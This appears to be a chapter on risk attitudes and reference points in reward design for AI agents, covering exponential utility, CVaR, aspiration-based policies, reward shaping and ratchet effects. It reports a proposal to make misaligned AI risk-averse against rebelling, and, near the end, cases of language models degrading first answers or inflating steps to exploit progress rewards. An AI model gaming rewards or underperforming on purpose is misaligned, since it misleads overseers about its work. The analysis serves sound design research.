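The simplest change to the 1992 function is to keep the loss weight of 2.25 and drop the curvature, as in the model that Merkle and colleagues used for the die experiment. The slope is then 2.25 below the reference point and 1 above it, so the function is concave.

With this function, an agent that has 60 and measures from 60 refuses gamble A by a margin of 6.1 points. If it measures from 100 or 140, the loss weight no longer affects the choice, and the margin falls to 1.1 points.

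The drawback is that the agent's caution depends on where it stands relative to its reference point. An agent with 60 is offered an even chance of winning 40 or losing 20, which gains 10 on average. If its reference point is 60, it declines, because losses count 2.25 times as much as gains, and a loss of 20 therefore outweighs a gain of 40. If its reference point is 100, it accepts.

Far below the reference point, the agent is neutral about risk. If it has 60 and its reference point is 140, it would stake all 60 on an even-money bet with a 51 percent chance of winning. That bet is favourable, so taking it is not gambling for resurrection, but a designer may not want a setback to make an agent willing to risk ruin for an expected gain of 1.2.

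### Exponential value

An exponential function removes this dependence. If v(z) = −e^(−αz), where α sets the degree of caution, then

−e^(−α(x − r)) = e^(αr) × (−e^(−αx))

The reference point multiplies the value of every option by the same positive number, so it can't change which option is best. An agent that fell from 140 to 60 therefore makes the same choices as one that always had 60. Present wealth doesn't affect the choice either, for the same reason.

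With α = 0.01, the agent considers gamble A as bad as a sure loss of 1.31, and gamble B (a one-in-twenty chance of winning 80, otherwise losing 4.5) as bad as a sure loss of 1.61. B loses less on average, but the agent dislikes it more because its results are more spread out. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) gives an approximation that explains this. For small α, an exponential agent finds a gamble as good as a sure amount roughly equal to the gamble's average result minus α/2 times its variance.

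This caution also lowers the value of good bets to the agent. The even chance of winning 40 or losing 20 gains 10 on average but is worth only 5.6 to the agent. It would refuse an even chance of losing 70 however much it stood to win, because the value of winning levels off.

Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz repeat an example from Jaquette in which the loss of performance is larger. At every second step the agent chooses between two gambles. The riskier one pays 4 or nothing with equal probability, an average of 2. The safer one pays 1 with probability 0.9 and 5 with probability 0.1, an average of 1.4. With α = 1, the agent prefers the safer gamble and gives up 30 percent of the average reward.

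Discounting causes a problem in the same example. Suppose each choice counts a quarter as much as the one before it. Shrinking the stakes makes an exponential agent bolder, so its best plan is to be careful the first time and take the risky gamble every time after that. But if the agent treats the second choice as the new present when it arrives, it wants to be careful again. It can keep to its plan if it records how far discounting has shrunk the stakes. An agent that doesn't discount has no such conflict.

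### Training language models toward exponential value

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to give language models an exponential attitude to risk. They build on a proposal by Thornley and MacAskill about AI systems whose goals differ from their makers' goals. For such a system, rebelling against humans would be a long shot with an enormous prize. If it cared only about its average resources, no affordable payment for cooperating would be worth more to it than that long shot. A modest payment could be enough if the value it placed on resources levelled off steeply enough. Thornley and MacAskill recommend the exponential form partly because trainers can reward it accurately without knowing what else the system owns or expects to receive.

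The team wrote short first-person descriptions of a risk-averse character, with α set at 0.01 per dollar. One copy of a model acted as the teacher, with a description in its instructions. A second copy, without the description, learned to respond as the teacher would to 960 open-ended situations, such as allocating research computing or making grants. None of these situations offered two options with numerical probabilities, the format of the main test.

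One test question shows how severe the target is. The model has $70,000 and chooses between two gambles:

- an 86 percent chance of winning $28,000 and a 14 percent chance of losing everything
- a 78 percent chance of winning $890,000 and a 22 percent chance of losing everything

An exponential agent correctly chooses the smaller prize, giving up about $665,000 on average to lower the chance of losing its money by eight percentage points. An α of 0.01 per dollar makes the agent only mildly risk-averse when the stakes are $10, but when they are thousands of dollars, its choice depends almost entirely on the chance of loss.

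Dhoot and colleagues rewrote the questions in new formats, for instance by hiding the choice inside a larger task. On two Qwen models, the best character-trained versions chose the target option 90 and 95 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 57 percent for versions trained on the test's own question format. On two Gemma models, training on the test format worked as well as character training or better.

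As side effects, the larger Gemma model became too cautious on every question that put it close to indifference, and all four models preferred immediate rewards more strongly. The sample question gives a bank balance but no past gains or losses, so the answer can't show whether the model would choose differently after losing half its money.

### Keeping the S-shaped curve

A designer may have reasons to keep a reward function with a convex loss region. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) distinguishes between agents that act as a user's proxy, which should copy the user's attitude to risk, and off-the-shelf tools, whose attitude to risk developers should set or tightly constrain. A proxy for someone who chases losses would presumably chase them too, and its developers would have to decide whether to allow that.

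The designer can keep the agent out of the convex region by putting the reference point at or below the worst result the agent can reach. If that result is 0, no outcome counts as a loss for the agent with 60. Under the 1992 function, keeping 60 is then worth 36.7 and gamble A 36.4, so the agent refuses the gamble. The agent loses little performance, since it values an even chance of winning 40 or losing 20, which has an expected gain of 10, about as much as a sure gain of 9.2.

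This protection holds only if the designer is right about the worst case. Suppose the designer believes the agent can't fall below 80 and sets the reference point there, but the agent falls to 60. Like the agent that lowered its goal to 80, it now accepts a half-size version of gamble A, so the unforeseen setback has created the incentive the design was supposed to exclude. Setting the reference point far too low guards against this and does little harm. The curve is nearly straight a long way above the reference point, so the agent merely becomes close to risk-neutral.

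Moving the reference point to the agent's present wealth after every step removes the desire to win back old losses, as settling them does, but it doesn't quite make the agent safe. With wealth of 60 and a reference point of 60, an agent using the 1992 function accepts a bet that wins 0.05 with probability 0.999 and loses 50 otherwise, though its average is very slightly negative. The curve flattens for large losses, so the agent gives the loss of 50 too little weight. An agent that can influence how its reference point moves may have further opportunities to take bad bets.

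An agent whose reference point is its own expectations is still tempted to gamble after an unexpected loss, until those expectations adjust. Removing the curvature from its reward function eliminates this temptation, as it does for the other reference points.

The table compares these designs for an agent that has 60 after an unexpected fall from 100.

| Value function | Gamble A | Even chance of winning 40 or losing 20 | Weak point |
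|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 function, measured from 100 | accepts | accepts | gambles to get back to 100 |
| Straight lines with a kink at 100 | refuses | accepts | neutral about any risk that stays below 100 |
| Straight lines with a kink at 60 | refuses | refuses | passes up good bets |
| Exponential, α = 0.01 | refuses | accepts | refuses any even bet that could lose 70 |
| 1992 function, measured from 0 | refuses | accepts | fails if the result can drop below 0 |
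| 1992 function, measured from 60 | refuses | refuses | passes up good bets, counts rare large losses too lightly |

### Thresholds and the average of the worst outcomes

Designers often want to state an objective as a level the agent should reach or stay above. If the agent maximizes its chance of reaching a target, the value function is a step function, which is not concave and rewards bold play.

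Conditional value at risk also contains a threshold but doesn't have this effect. It is the average of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 10 percent. That average can't exceed the average of all outcomes, so a gamble that loses on average always scores below keeping the money. If the score is the average of the worst half of outcomes, gamble A scores 55, because it loses 5 in all of them.

The threshold appears when we write the score as a maximum. For the worst share s of outcomes, it equals the largest value, over all levels η, of

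η − (1/s) × average shortfall below η

For any fixed η, this sums a function that rises steeply below η and is flat above it, which is a concave kink. An agent that falls short of η therefore has no reason to accept poor odds to reach it. But the flat part makes the agent indifferent between outcomes above η. If η is 50 and the agent has 60, gamble A leaves it at 55 or 100, and both score the same as 60, so the agent has no reason to take or refuse the gamble. Giving the average return a small weight in the objective would break the tie.

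This objective is harder to pursue over many steps than to apply to a single gamble. *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria* (Bäuerle and Ott, 2011) shows that the agent needs to remember only its current state and a threshold, from which it subtracts each cost as it occurs. Without discounting, this is equivalent to judging the final result against one fixed level. If the agent instead recalculates the average of its worst outcomes at each step, it may abandon its original plan. Bäuerle and Ott suggest that the decision-maker use the threshold, rather than the share of worst outcomes, as the lasting measure of how cautious she is.

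Their numerical example is a casino game that strongly favours the player. She starts with 5 units, plays five rounds with an 80 percent chance of winning each, and can stake any whole number of units up to what she has. Staking everything each time gives the highest average final total, about 52 units, but she ends with 160 only about a third of the time and with nothing otherwise.

As she gives more weight to bad outcomes, she stakes less and the possible results move closer together. When she looks only at the worst 8 percent of outcomes, her best policy raises their average from 0 to 5.36. But it lowers the average of the worst 88 percent from 36.91 to 5.94, and the boldest policy does far better on that measure. When she looks only at the worst 2.5 percent, she never bets and keeps her 5 units, in a game she would win four times out of five.

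### Aiming for an average and no more

All of the objectives so far require the agent to maximize some score. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) instead require the agent's average total to fall within a range that the user chooses. They mainly worry that an agent that maximizes a flawed score will find extreme ways to raise it.

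The agent keeps an aspiration and changes it after each stroke of luck. Suppose it is to end with 70 on average. Once it has picked an action, the policies open to it could average anything from 50 to 90, so 70 lies exactly halfway. Then chance intervenes:

| | Range of averages now possible | New aspiration |
|---|---|---|
| Bad luck, half the time | 20 to 60 | 40 |
| Good luck, half the time | 80 to 120 | 100 |

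The new aspiration keeps the same relative position in the new range, here the middle. The two possible aspirations average 70, so the original instruction still holds when judged from the start. If the aspiration is an interval, the agent moves it in the same way and narrows it if it no longer fits in the new range.

After bad luck, the best average an agent could reach would be 60, so if its target were fixed at 70, only a lucky gamble would get it there. Under the rule of Dima and colleagues, the target has already fallen, and the agent can always meet it without making up its losses. This target depends on what the agent can still achieve, whereas most reference points that people seem to use depend on what has already happened.

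The rule gives the agent no reason to gamble for resurrection, but by itself it gives no reason to avoid long shots either. Suppose the agent has 60, wants an average of 60, and can keep its money, take gamble A, or take an action that averages 61. The algorithm of Dima and colleagues first picks a candidate action freely, perhaps at random, and then mixes it with another that counteracts it. If it picks A, it takes A with probability two-thirds and the action that averages 61 with probability one-third, for an average of exactly 60.

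A designer can steer the agent's free choice toward actions whose results vary little, one of several criteria that Dima and colleagues list. The method also handles several measures at once, so the user could ask for an average of 60 and at most a 5 percent chance of ruin. By design, such an agent won't earn more than its aspiration, even when it easily could.

The guarantee holds when the agent plans in a finite environment that it knows and in which no state recurs. Preliminary experiments with a single measure suggest that an agent could also learn the quantities it needs.

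### When losses stop counting

All of these designs share one weakness. The value function acts on the losses the agent experiences, which may be smaller than the losses that occur. If an agent with 60 can lose at most 60, its final wealth is zero whenever the gamble loses 60 or more, and rises with the gamble's result above that point. This payoff is convex, like a hedge fund manager's pay.

An even chance of winning 100 or losing 150 loses 25 on average, but it is worth +20 to a risk-neutral agent whose losses stop at 60. A concave value function may outweigh this effect, and the exponential agent with α = 0.01 refuses the bet. But the same agent accepts a worse gamble that wins 100 nine times in ten and otherwise loses 10,000. That gamble loses 910 on average, but the agent accepts it because its own loss still stops at 60 and somebody else bears the other 9,940.

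Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, study agents whose task ends when a budget runs out. In their example, the budget is a person's satisfaction with an AI assistant, and the person ends the conversation when it reaches zero. The assistant can ask for more detail, which adds 1 for certain, or choose one of two answers:

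| Answer | Possible effects | True average | Average at a budget of 10, last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| moderate | 90% chance of +10, 10% chance of −20 | 7 | 8 |
| extreme | 95% chance of +10, 5% chance of −100 | 4.5 | 9 |

With only 10 left to lose, the assistant treats the possible loss of 100 as a loss of 10, so it gives the extreme answer. On the last round, it would do this with any budget below 50.

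When more rounds remain, the assistant also loses future rewards if the conversation ends, which pushes it toward caution. At a budget of 30, the extreme answer still scores better for the current round, 8 against 7, but it carries a 5 percent chance of ending the conversation at once, while the moderate answer carries none. With enough rounds remaining, the assistant would choose the moderate answer. Jarne Ornia and colleagues call the push toward gambling limited liability and the push toward caution survival. Both come from maximizing the total reward, which is all the designer asked for, and not from a preference about risk.

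Penalizing the agent for the whole loss, including the part beyond its budget, would restore the true averages of 7 and 4.5 in the last round. That may be easy in a simulator, but it is harder when the damage falls on someone outside the system and nobody measures it.

In Chen's environment, by contrast, every loss counts in full against the agent, but the penalty for ruin is the same whether the agent lands exactly on the floor or far below it. In the declining version that led the agent to gamble at 16 or less, the penalty was 100,000 and the agent valued each step at 95 percent of the one before. Both of the agent's actions lose on average, so ruin is certain and the gamble can only postpone it.

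The result therefore depends on discounting. Without it, the penalty is equally large whenever it comes, and the agent can only try to limit its other losses. At 16 or less, the safe action loses 16 and ends the run, while gambling loses more than 30 on average, so the agent takes the safe action. A designer who has to include a penalty for failure can remove the incentive to gamble by not discounting the penalty.

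In growing environments, the same floor produces something like loss aversion. Chen measured how much a loss lowers the agent's prospects compared with how much a win raises them. With a safe action that gains 1 and a risky one that wins 24 or loses 30, the ratio settles at about 2.2 far from the floor, close to the 1992 loss-aversion weight of 2.25, although the rewards are linear. Unequal stakes explain only a little of this, since the ratio is still 2.14 with equal stakes, a 65 percent chance of winning and a discount factor of 0.95.

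Growth also creates a convex stretch just above the floor. There the agent takes small safe steps until it is rich enough to survive one loss from the risky action, and each step is worth more than the last because it starts closer to that point. The agent might therefore accept a small, slightly unfavourable bet that could get it there sooner with no risk of reaching the floor, even though it refuses the much better bet that could ruin it.

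These patterns held in simulations with 495 sets of parameters and when random noise blurred the results of each action. A program that learned by trial and error, without knowing the probabilities, also reproduced them. Chen's agents had only two actions and one quantity to protect, and larger learning systems might behave differently.

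## How an agent can profit from a reference point that moves

An agent that lowers its reference point quickly after a loss soon has nothing to win back, which removes its reason to gamble for resurrection. But the agent's own results move the reference point, so it may do badly now to make its later results look better. For example, it might lose money on purpose to earn a reward for winning it back, or work slowly so that nobody expects more.

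### Why a round trip should earn nothing

Suppose an agent's reward at each step is the change in its wealth, so its reference point is always its previous level. When we add up the rewards, every level in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels:

(w₁ − w₀) + (w₂ − w₁) + (w₃ − w₂) = w₃ − w₀

When each reward is the change from the previous level, the rewards form a telescoping sum. An agent that goes from 100 to 140, then to 60 and back to 100 collects +40, −80 and +40, which add up to zero, so it earns nothing however many times it repeats the loop.

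A designer who worries that losses will make the agent desperate might let the reference point drop to the new level without counting the fall as a loss. The agent is then rewarded for rises but not penalized for falls. The table compares this rule with two others, for an agent that rises to 140 and stays there and for one that twice falls to 60 and recovers.

| Reward for | 100, 140, then no change | 100, 140, 60, 140, 60, 140 |
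|---|---|---|
| every change | 40 | 40 |
| rises only | 40 | 200 |
| new highs only | 40 | 40 |

Ignoring falls doesn't stop the agent from gambling either. Gamble A (a one-in-ten chance of winning 40, otherwise losing 5) gives this agent an average reward of +4, although the gamble reduces its wealth by 0.5 on average. To prevent this, a fall has to count in full before the reference point moves down.

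Discounting creates a smaller loophole. If the agent values a reward one step later at 90 percent of its immediate value, going from 100 to 140 and back is worth 40 − 36 = 4, while staying at 100 is worth nothing.

### The bicycle that went in circles

Engineers often use extra rewards to guide a learning program towards its task, a practice called reward shaping. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance on a bicycle and then ride to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not penalize it for riding away, so it rode around the starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

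Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, simplifies the problem to a bicycle on a short road. Each move earns −1, and the bicycle must move right three times before a final move reaches the goal and earns 100. If the designer adds 3 for every move to the right, moving right and then back earns 2 − 1 = +1, so the bicycle does best by going back and forth without ever reaching the goal. If the designer also subtracts 3 for every move back, the round trip earns −2, as it did with the original rewards.

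The general rule comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds this reward for moving from s to s′:

F = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. The best policy then stays the best. Klassen's slides give the proof, which subtracts Φ(s) from the value of every action in state s and checks that the results satisfy the Bellman equation for the new rewards. Since the same amount comes off every action, their order doesn't change. With wealth as the potential and γ = 0.9, the trip from 100 to 140 and back now adds −19 in total, and so does staying at 100 for two steps.

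Ng and colleagues also proved that any other extra reward can make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the environment. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* showed that potential-based shaping has the same effect on learning as starting the agent with different Q-value estimates.

So a reference point that follows the agent is harmless if every change counts equally, but it also has no effect on the best policy. With loss aversion, it does have an effect. With a loss weight of 2.25 and no curvature, losing 40 and regaining it scores 40 − 90 = −50, so the agent has no incentive to go in loops. But it also avoids useful detours, such as spending 40 now to get 50 back later, which leaves it 10 richer but scores 50 − 90 = −40.

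The full 1992 value function brings the loops back, because many small gains are worth more than one large gain of the same total. A loss of 40 in a single step has a value of −57.8. Regaining it in 1,000 steps of 0.04 has a value of +58.9, so the loop has a net value of about 1. In general, the agent comes out ahead whenever it takes a loss in one step and recovers it in more than about 860 equal steps. This would take a person a lot of patience, but a program could do it easily. The curvature that makes gambling for resurrection attractive also makes these loops possible, and removing it prevents both.

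A designer can still make some improvements count for more than others. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) describes a reward for a critic, a program that learns to give useful advice on another program's proposals. The critic earns more when a proposal's score rises from 0.9 to 0.95 than when it rises from 0.1 to 0.15, but it loses exactly as much for a decline as it earns for the opposite improvement. The reward is the difference between two values of a curved function of the score, so the critic earns nothing overall when a score changes and then returns to where it started.

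### Reference points that fall faster than they rise

The same reasoning gives a condition for the adaptation rule. Suppose the reward at each step is the gap between the agent's outcome and its reference point, which then closes a share θ of that gap. If the agent goes round a loop that returns the reference point to where it started, the reference point's rises and falls must cancel:

θ(gain) × total gains = θ(loss) × total losses

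The agent can profit from a fall and recovery when θ(loss) is larger than θ(gain). For example, suppose the reference point drops all the way after a loss but closes only half the gap after a gain. A fall from 100 to 60 counts as a loss of 40. If the agent then returns to 100 and stays there, it receives gains of 40, 20, 10 and so on, which add up to 80. Its net gain is 40, even though it ends where it began.

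With a loss weight of 2.25 and no curvature, the loop is profitable only if the reference point falls more than 2.25 times as fast as it rises. The Ohio State students' reference points rose faster than they fell, which makes such loops unprofitable. The drawback of their pattern is that it keeps an agent below its reference point more than half the time.

### Paying only for new highs

If the agent is rewarded only for raising its peak, its total reward is its final peak minus its starting peak, so it can't collect reward by repeatedly falling and climbing back. But a peak that never comes down also keeps the agent below its reference point longest. The agent with 60 and a peak of 140 gets no reward for its first 80 units of recovery, and if its value function is convex over losses, it prefers the longer shot, gamble B.

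A designer therefore has to choose between letting the reference point drop after a loss, which risks rewarding the agent for losing again, and holding it in place, which leaves the agent wanting to win the loss back. This trade-off is severe only if falls count too little or the value function is convex over losses. If every change counts in full and the value function is linear, neither problem arises.

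An agent rewarded only for new highs can still earn something from luck. Suppose its wealth moves up or down at random, with a typical step of 5 and no tendency to grow. Over 100 steps it earns about 200 on average if only rises count, about 40 if only new highs count, and nothing if rises and falls both count. Over 10,000 steps the averages are about 20,000, 400 and zero. Rewarding new highs therefore encourages pointless swings much less than rewarding every rise, but an agent that earns only this reward still has a reason to take risks at its peak.

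Penalizing the drawdown instead can make the agent avoid gains. Suppose it has 100 and could rise to 140 before slipping back to 130. It would be 30 richer but 10 below its peak. If it weighs each unit of drawdown more heavily than 3 units of wealth, it prefers to stay at 100.

### Targets that rise with performance

A telescoping reward works well for wealth, where the designer cares about the final level, but badly for something like sales, where the designer wants a good result every month. If a salesperson's bonus is the change in sales from the previous month, the bonuses over a year add up to this December's sales minus last December's, because the sales of the other eleven months cancel out.

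Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, studied an enterprise whose current performance helps set its future targets. The enterprise has to weigh the reward for doing well now against harder targets later. Bhaskar, in *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined*, notes that the problem featured prominently in early studies of Soviet planning. When a factory met or beat its plan, the planners raised its target for the following years, which gave its manager less reason to make an effort.

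A simple version of the model appears in Bojilov, Brahm and Poblete (2025), *Measuring the Output Reduction due to Incentive Ratcheting in the Field*. A salesperson who sells s earns a commission of β on each unit above the goal, and the effort costs s²/2. Each extra unit sold also raises next month's goal by ρ, and the salesperson values next month's money at a fraction δ of today's. Leaving out personal differences, the best choice is

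s = β × (1 − δρ)

because an extra sale earns β now and loses βρ next month. With β = 100 and δ = 0.9, the salesperson sells 100 if the goal never moves, 55 if it rises by half of each extra sale, and 10 if it rises by the whole sale.

Under the θ rule, an extra sale also raises later goals, by a smaller amount each month. The best choice becomes β × (1 − δ)/(1 − δ + δθ). Sales fall to 18 when θ = 0.5 and to about 53 even when θ = 0.1. The agent therefore puts in much more effort when the goal rises slowly.

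### Selling drinks in Chile

Bojilov and colleagues tested the model at CCU, Chile's largest drinks company, where about half of a salesperson's pay depended on sales relative to monthly goals. Until August 2016, supervisors in some units set the goals as they saw fit. After that, the company used a published formula for everyone.

Bojilov and colleagues estimated how strongly each supervisor had ratcheted, meaning raised goals after good months. On a scale where 0 means not at all, the average was 0.62 and the standard deviation 0.34. Among about 320 salespeople, those whose supervisors had ratcheted one standard deviation more raised their sales by about 19 percent more after the reform. Going from no ratcheting to some hurt sales twice as much as going from an average amount to a high one. Eliminating ratcheting would have raised sales by an estimated 34 to 39 percent, which the researchers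 treat as an upper bound because no company can credibly promise to ignore past results.

The new formula also ratchets. Each month's goal is the sum of 25 percent of last month's sales, 15 percent of sales the month before, 10 percent of sales the month before that and 50 percent of sales in the same month a year earlier. The weights add up to 1, so a patient salesperson in the simple model would gain almost nothing from an extra sale. A salesperson who looked only three months ahead would ignore half the effect on future goals, which may be one reason sales still rose.

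In 507,152 daily records from after the reform, salespeople who began the day with 80 to 90 percent of their monthly goal sold 8.3 percent less that day than those who were further behind. The drop was 11.8 percent between 90 and 100 percent of the goal, and 27 percent above 120 percent. Marathon runners, by contrast, tend to speed up when a target time is within reach. Salespeople may slow down instead because beating a goal leads to a harder one, but customers who have already stocked up may also order less, and the commission stops rising at 125 percent of the goal.

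The evidence from the reform is strong but not conclusive. Before the reform, salespeople under heavier ratcheting sold less, but the difference was not statistically significant. Nearly half of the salespeople also changed supervisors when the reform took effect. Bojilov and colleagues also cite Bellemare and Shearer's experiments with tree planters, who cut their effort by around 20 percent when they learned that their pay rate would depend on their early output.

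Other studies suggest that the effect depends on the workplace. In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, an experiment by Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), competition in the labour market nearly eliminated the effect. *The Ratchet Effect* used yearly surveys of high-level managers from 2011 to 2019 and found that their targets rose after good years. But the managers then considered their targets easier to reach. This counts against the theory, because a higher target discourages effort only if it becomes harder to reach, and a manager whose prospects have improved may not mind it.

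### Lowering expectations on purpose

An agent that measures outcomes against its own expectations can profit by expecting little, since receiving 100 counts as a gain if it expected 60 but as a loss if it expected 140. Kőszegi and Rabin rule this out by assuming that people predict their own behaviour correctly. That assumption need not hold for a learning program that influences its own baseline.

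Recent cases with language models involve baselines and rewards for progress, without loss aversion or a convex loss region. In the clearest case, Mehrab, Alomari and colleagues (2026) trained a model to find parts of objects in pictures, such as the handle of a mug (*Reasoning-Guided Part-Level Visual Grounding via Reinforcement Learning*). The model drew a box, criticized it and drew a final one. One reward was for improvement over the first box, and when that was the only comparison rewarded, the accuracy of the first boxes collapsed towards zero.

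The model also earned a reward for the first box, but that was not enough to prevent this. If the two rewards have equal weight, the first box's score is added once and subtracted once, so a careless first box does not reduce the total reward. Mehrab and colleagues instead compared the final box with the better of the first box and the result of a separate, strong model, so that a bad first box could no longer lower the reference point.

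*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a similar bonus for a system called SCoRe, which answers each question twice. The bonus is the second answer's score minus the first's, multiplied by a number α that is ideally above 1. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, two correct answers earn a total of 2, while a wrong answer followed by a correct one earns 1 + α. When α is above 1, the model can therefore earn more by getting the first answer wrong. Training also penalizes the model for departing from the original model's answers, most strictly for first answers in a stage before the bonus applies, which should make this less likely. On a set of mathematics problems, the share of correct first answers rose from 52.6 to 60 percent.

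*Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) reports that models degraded their first answers in its own code, and it now includes a check for this. First answers did not get worse in the reported runs, but the paper treats that result as a control and bases no claim on it. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports that models rewarded for individual steps of a solution learned to write more steps, which is a different way to exploit progress rewards.

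*RECIPE* (2026), which trains a model to plan procedures, subtracts the score that the earlier steps would get on their own. Subtracting this baseline doesn't change the best policy as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the action. But the agent may be unable to beat a baseline it can't move. In the picture task, a model earns nothing for improving on its first box if its final box is still worse than the outside model's, so Mehrab and colleagues also reward each box for its own accuracy.
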